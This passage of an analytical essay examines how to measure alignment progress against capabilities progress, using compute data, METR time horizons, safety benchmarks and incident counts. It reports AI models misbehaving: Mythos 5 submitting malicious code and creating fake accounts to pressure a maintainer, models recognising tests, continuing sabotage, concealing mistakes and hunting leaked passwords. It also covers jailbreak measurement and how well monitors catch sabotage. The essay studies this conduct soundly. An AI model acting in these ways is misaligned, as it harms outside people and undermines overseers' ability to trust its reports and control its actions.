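| Safety learning also grows with the number of chips | 59% | 35% |
| Danger continues after the endpoint at a quarter of its rate | 96% | 85% |
| Danger continues at its full rate | 99.98% | 99.25% |

If knowledge fades, the higher safety share still helps, but it cuts total hazard by 29 percent instead of 37. Fading does more harm to the companion paper's plan of learning first and developing later. To succeed, that plan would need productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69, so it would fail even if the fit were correct. Gan models the fading as gradual. The abrupt failure that Sammy Martin describes, in which methods stop working at some level of capability, would be more dangerous for a company that had done most of its safety work early.

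The third row concerns an assumption that favours thinking in ratios. In Gan's baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the number of chips, so a company that devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety learns no faster after its total compute has grown eightfold. Capability research does get faster as chips accumulate. If part of safety learning also speeds up with more chips, a company can become much safer without changing its ratio. This weakens the case for doing safety work early but does not overturn it, because early knowledge still protects more of what follows.

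The assumption that danger ends at the endpoint has the largest effect. Gan justifies it with a version of Carlsmith's plan, in which AI that people still control helps align its successors, but that plan may fail. Cotton-Barratt also expects the safety tax to peak around or after Gan's endpoint. In Gan's tests of continuing danger, the hazard after the endpoint falls by only about 8 percent a month, because the company returns to using its usual 5 percent of compute for safety just as it starts to operate its most dangerous model.

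## Whether measured inputs track measured progress

Gan had to infer the productivity of safety research from forecasters' guesses because nobody has measured it. With good records, we could estimate that productivity directly and check whether alignment has gained on capabilities in the years or companies where alignment got a larger share of the inputs. We would need separate data series for the inputs and outputs of both alignment and capabilities research. The input ratio would also have to vary a good deal, because a constant ratio can't explain changes in relative progress.

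Comparing progress in alignment and capabilities requires an alignment measure that doesn't change just because capabilities do. If an alignment score rises whenever a model knows more, spending on capabilities will raise it too, and alignment will seem to keep pace even if nobody works on it. Capability gains can also lower the score, because some kinds of misbehaviour take skill. A model can then look less aligned than its predecessor only because it is more capable.

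Alignment research has no time series even for its inputs. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent of research compute covers one week, and the estimate of 400 full-time safety researchers covers one year.

### Capabilities inputs and outputs

Capabilities research has better records, at least of how fast its staff (two- to threefold a year) and chips (about 3.3-fold a year) are growing. To measure outputs, many forecasters use the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025, is now up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and doubles about every 3.6 months.

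The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

The horizon is growing tenfold a year, while the index's annual rise of 14 points is less than 10 percent, though both measure much the same models. If research effort triples every year, using the horizon as the level of technology gives a naive estimate of r of 2.1, and using the index gives 0.08. Neither estimate means much, because the index, like an Elo rating, has an arbitrary zero, and nobody has shown that a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as good. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

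*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) connects inputs to outputs more directly than most studies. It uses OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates to work out how much compute the company used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, this compute and the time horizon of OpenAI's models both follow roughly straight lines with almost the same slope.

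Their explanation starts from the Jones law, with experimental compute as the only research input. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When everything grows steadily and training and experiments keep the same shares of compute,

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down after 2028, the model delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033.

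Two quantities that both grow steadily will always look related, so Whitfill and colleagues ran a second test. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stayed the same and only the compute changed. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The data span about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the trend flattens a little at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive. The comparison also tests only whether more training compute lengthens the horizon. That more research produces better algorithms, which matters more for input ratios, is still an assumption.

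Recent figures are hard to reconcile with the model. Whitfill and colleagues started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If the horizon now grows tenfold a year, the model implies that OpenAI's research and training compute is growing about tenfold a year too. But industry-wide growth has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The mismatch may arise partly because a single company can expand its research compute faster than the industry grows by reassigning chips, or because METR has changed its tasks. AI labour, which the model leaves out, may also be speeding up research.

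### Whether AI labour has sped up research

If AI labour were already a large research input, progress might have accelerated at the companies that use it most. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had not seen a significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

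Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different account the next month. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both could be right. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more effort to keep the same pace, and AI labour may have supplied the extra effort. The index would then have risen steadily with AI's help and more slowly without it. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know how fast DeepMind's staff and research compute grew over the same period.

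The amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what growth in code output implies about the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish. If they produce eight times as much code, either most of the extra code adds little or projects now use more code in place of other work. One reader of Kwa's analysis reported that easier coding let a team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

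Access to a company's internal data has not settled the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. To avoid helping rivals, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it.

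### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Alignment has no equivalent of the time horizon, but it has had benchmarks for years. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They calculated, from the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests, the weighted average that best captures the differences between the models, then checked how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed this general score.

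Scores on many safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely followed general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, did not improve in step with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary capabilities progress as safety progress, a practice they called safetywashing. They advised researchers to build benchmarks whose scores don't follow capability.

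If an alignment benchmark correlates closely with capability, it can't be used to compare the two fields' inputs, because we can't tell which field's work raised the score. It can still be useful for other purposes, since a model that gives fewer false answers is safer in some respects whatever caused the improvement. A weak correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark suitable for the comparison, because scores assigned by coin flips would also be unrelated to capability. A suitable alignment measure has to give stable results, predict how models behave in use, and vary among models of equal capability.

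### Misbehaviour across generations

Tests that give models long tasks are more realistic than the older benchmarks, but capability also affects their results. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

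AISI then built a simulated test to measure how common such behaviour is. In each of 100 scenarios, a model gets a difficult hacking exercise with a defined target, a summary of earlier failed attempts and what looks like an open internet connection. The model could reach the goal by attacking an outside software project, but its instructions don't allow this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code with the companies' cyber safeguards switched off.

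| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
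| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's models got steadily worse, while Anthropic's got much worse and then much better. No production function with smoothly growing inputs would produce Anthropic's pattern. The low rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may also reflect weak capabilities more than good alignment, since both models gave up mostly because of obstacles such as failing to create an account. Part of the rise in the rate from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 could therefore be progress in capabilities.

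The later fall is just as hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. If a model attacked in 60 percent of the runs it didn't recognise as alignment tests and in none of the others, learning to recognise 98 percent of the tests would reduce its measured attack rate to 1.2 percent without changing its behaviour in real use.

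Recognising a simulation can also raise the rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. AISI still regards the attacks as violations because the instructions prohibited them whether or not the environment was real.

Small changes to a test can affect measured misbehaviour as much as a new generation of models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke the model, unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Misbehaviour rates can be compared over time only if testers keep the wording fixed, but a company that learns the wording can train its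 models to pass.

Results also depend on whether testers question a model or watch it work. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before Mythos 5's attack in July and edited its summary of the task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run when left to continue its task. Someone who only asked questions would therefore have recorded a large improvement even though the model's behaviour had hardly changed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

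UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research show the same disagreement between measures. In these tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own, and both refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. A reader could report progress, no change or decline, depending on which of the three results they chose.

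One result suggests that alignment work has had an effect. After investigating incidents in its own tests, Anthropic found that biased reasoning, in which a model rationalizes its approach as acceptable, had declined over time across its production models, although Mythos 5 was an outlier. The company suspects that changes to its training environments explain the decline, but it could not find a single root cause for the bias. It also has not said how much research went into those changes, so the result cannot be used to estimate progress per unit of input.

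### Jailbreaks and incident counts

Testers can measure resistance to jailbreaks in a better unit, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak works on a whole category of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. Unlike an index score, hours have a true zero, so a model can meaningfully be called twice as hard to break.

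The measure still depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such methods improve, the hours needed to jailbreak a system can fall even if its defences stay the same. Resistance to misuse is also only part of safety. A company can increase that resistance by adding filters around a model, without making the model itself pursue what people intend more reliably.

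Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they depend on how much people use the models and how hard people look for incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company's models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked passwords to outside services and uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI also set future disclosure deadlines of six business days for straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation.

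The new rules will probably raise the number of published incidents, whether models behave better or worse. The count can also rise while incidents per unit of work fall. If AI agents do ten times as much work and cause twice as many incidents, the rate has fallen by 80 percent. But if models get better at hiding what they do, the recorded rate can fall even though the true rate is rising.

### Outside reviews

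An outside review can weigh all this evidence together. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. METR quotes Anthropic as calling the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, and in 2025 it agreed that the risk was very low. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

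That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the most relevant review for alignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

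So a verdict of low risk doesn't measure alignment. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a misaligned model of its ability has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 0.02 percent. A year later, alignment research has cut the chance of misalignment to 10 percent, but capabilities research has raised the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe to 5 percent. The risk is now 0.5 percent, or 25 times as high, even though alignment has improved. A company can also get verdicts of low risk for years without making any progress on alignment, as long as its models remain too weak to do much damage.

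In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These reviews cover different dangers and are based on different levels of access, so they don't form a series either.

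### Field size and progress in other sciences

Other sciences have longer records, though their progress is usually measured by citations. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Within each subject, they examined whether new papers displaced those already widely cited as the number of papers published each year grew.

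In larger fields, a smaller proportion of new papers changed the direction of later work, and the best-known papers remained the most cited from year to year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

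Chu and Evans suggest that researchers facing a flood of papers can't read enough to notice new ideas, so they rely on work that everyone knows. If this is right, adding people to a large field may bring a less than proportional increase in fundamental progress, and a field with a hundredth of the people may make more than a hundredth of the progress. The larger field would then have a smaller proportion of people who produce its important results, a difference that Lotka's law leaves out.

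The evidence doesn't carry over easily to AI. Citations measure attention, and a field can make steady progress while researchers keep citing the same classic papers. Capabilities researchers can get noticed by showing that a method saves compute, even if nobody has read their earlier work. Alignment researchers more often have to persuade others by argument, so a growing number of papers might hurt their field more. The study also follows fields as they expand, when much else about them is changing, so something other than size may be slowing their progress.

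### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could start to collect. Several would show whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. Companies could test AI systems on tasks typical of each field and compare how fast the scores improve, but there are still too few tests for safety work. They could also cheaply survey staff on different teams about how many hours a week AI saves them, though people judge their own productivity badly. A randomised comparison of people working with and without AI would be more reliable but cost much more.

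Other measures concern the oversight gap, or how far oversight falls short of what AI research needs. A company can instruct an AI to sabotage experiments inside a copy of the company's systems and record how often its monitoring catches the attempt. It can track how many pieces of AI-written code and analysis turn out to have defects, and how closely people had reviewed them. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than before. The company can also count real attempts by AI systems to subvert research.

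Chan and colleagues advise reading the measures together because each leaves some things out. For example, a rise in defects would be more worrying if AI systems were also making more of a company's important decisions. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and publish only industry totals.

With a small addition, the sabotage test could separate progress in alignment from progress in capabilities. A company would keep its old models and monitoring methods and test them in different combinations with the new ones. The figures here are invented.

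| | Old model's sabotage | New model's sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitoring | 90% caught | 60% caught |
| New monitoring | 97% caught | 80% caught |

The new model is harder to catch, so the old monitoring's result drops by 30 percentage points. Better monitoring recovers 20 of them. The company has made progress in oversight, as the second row shows, but it has not kept up with its own models. Comparing only last year's result (90 percent) with this year's (80 percent) would show the decline but not the progress. If the new monitoring uses the new model, part of the 20-point gain comes from capabilities research.

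A company could repeat the exercise with every release and publish it alongside the regular breakdown of compute that Dean and Larsen propose. Three companies doing this every quarter for three years would produce 36 pairs of input and output figures for each field. If their safety shares all rose together, those pairs would be far less informative than 36 independent ones. They would be more informative if one company changed its safety share sharply while the others did not.
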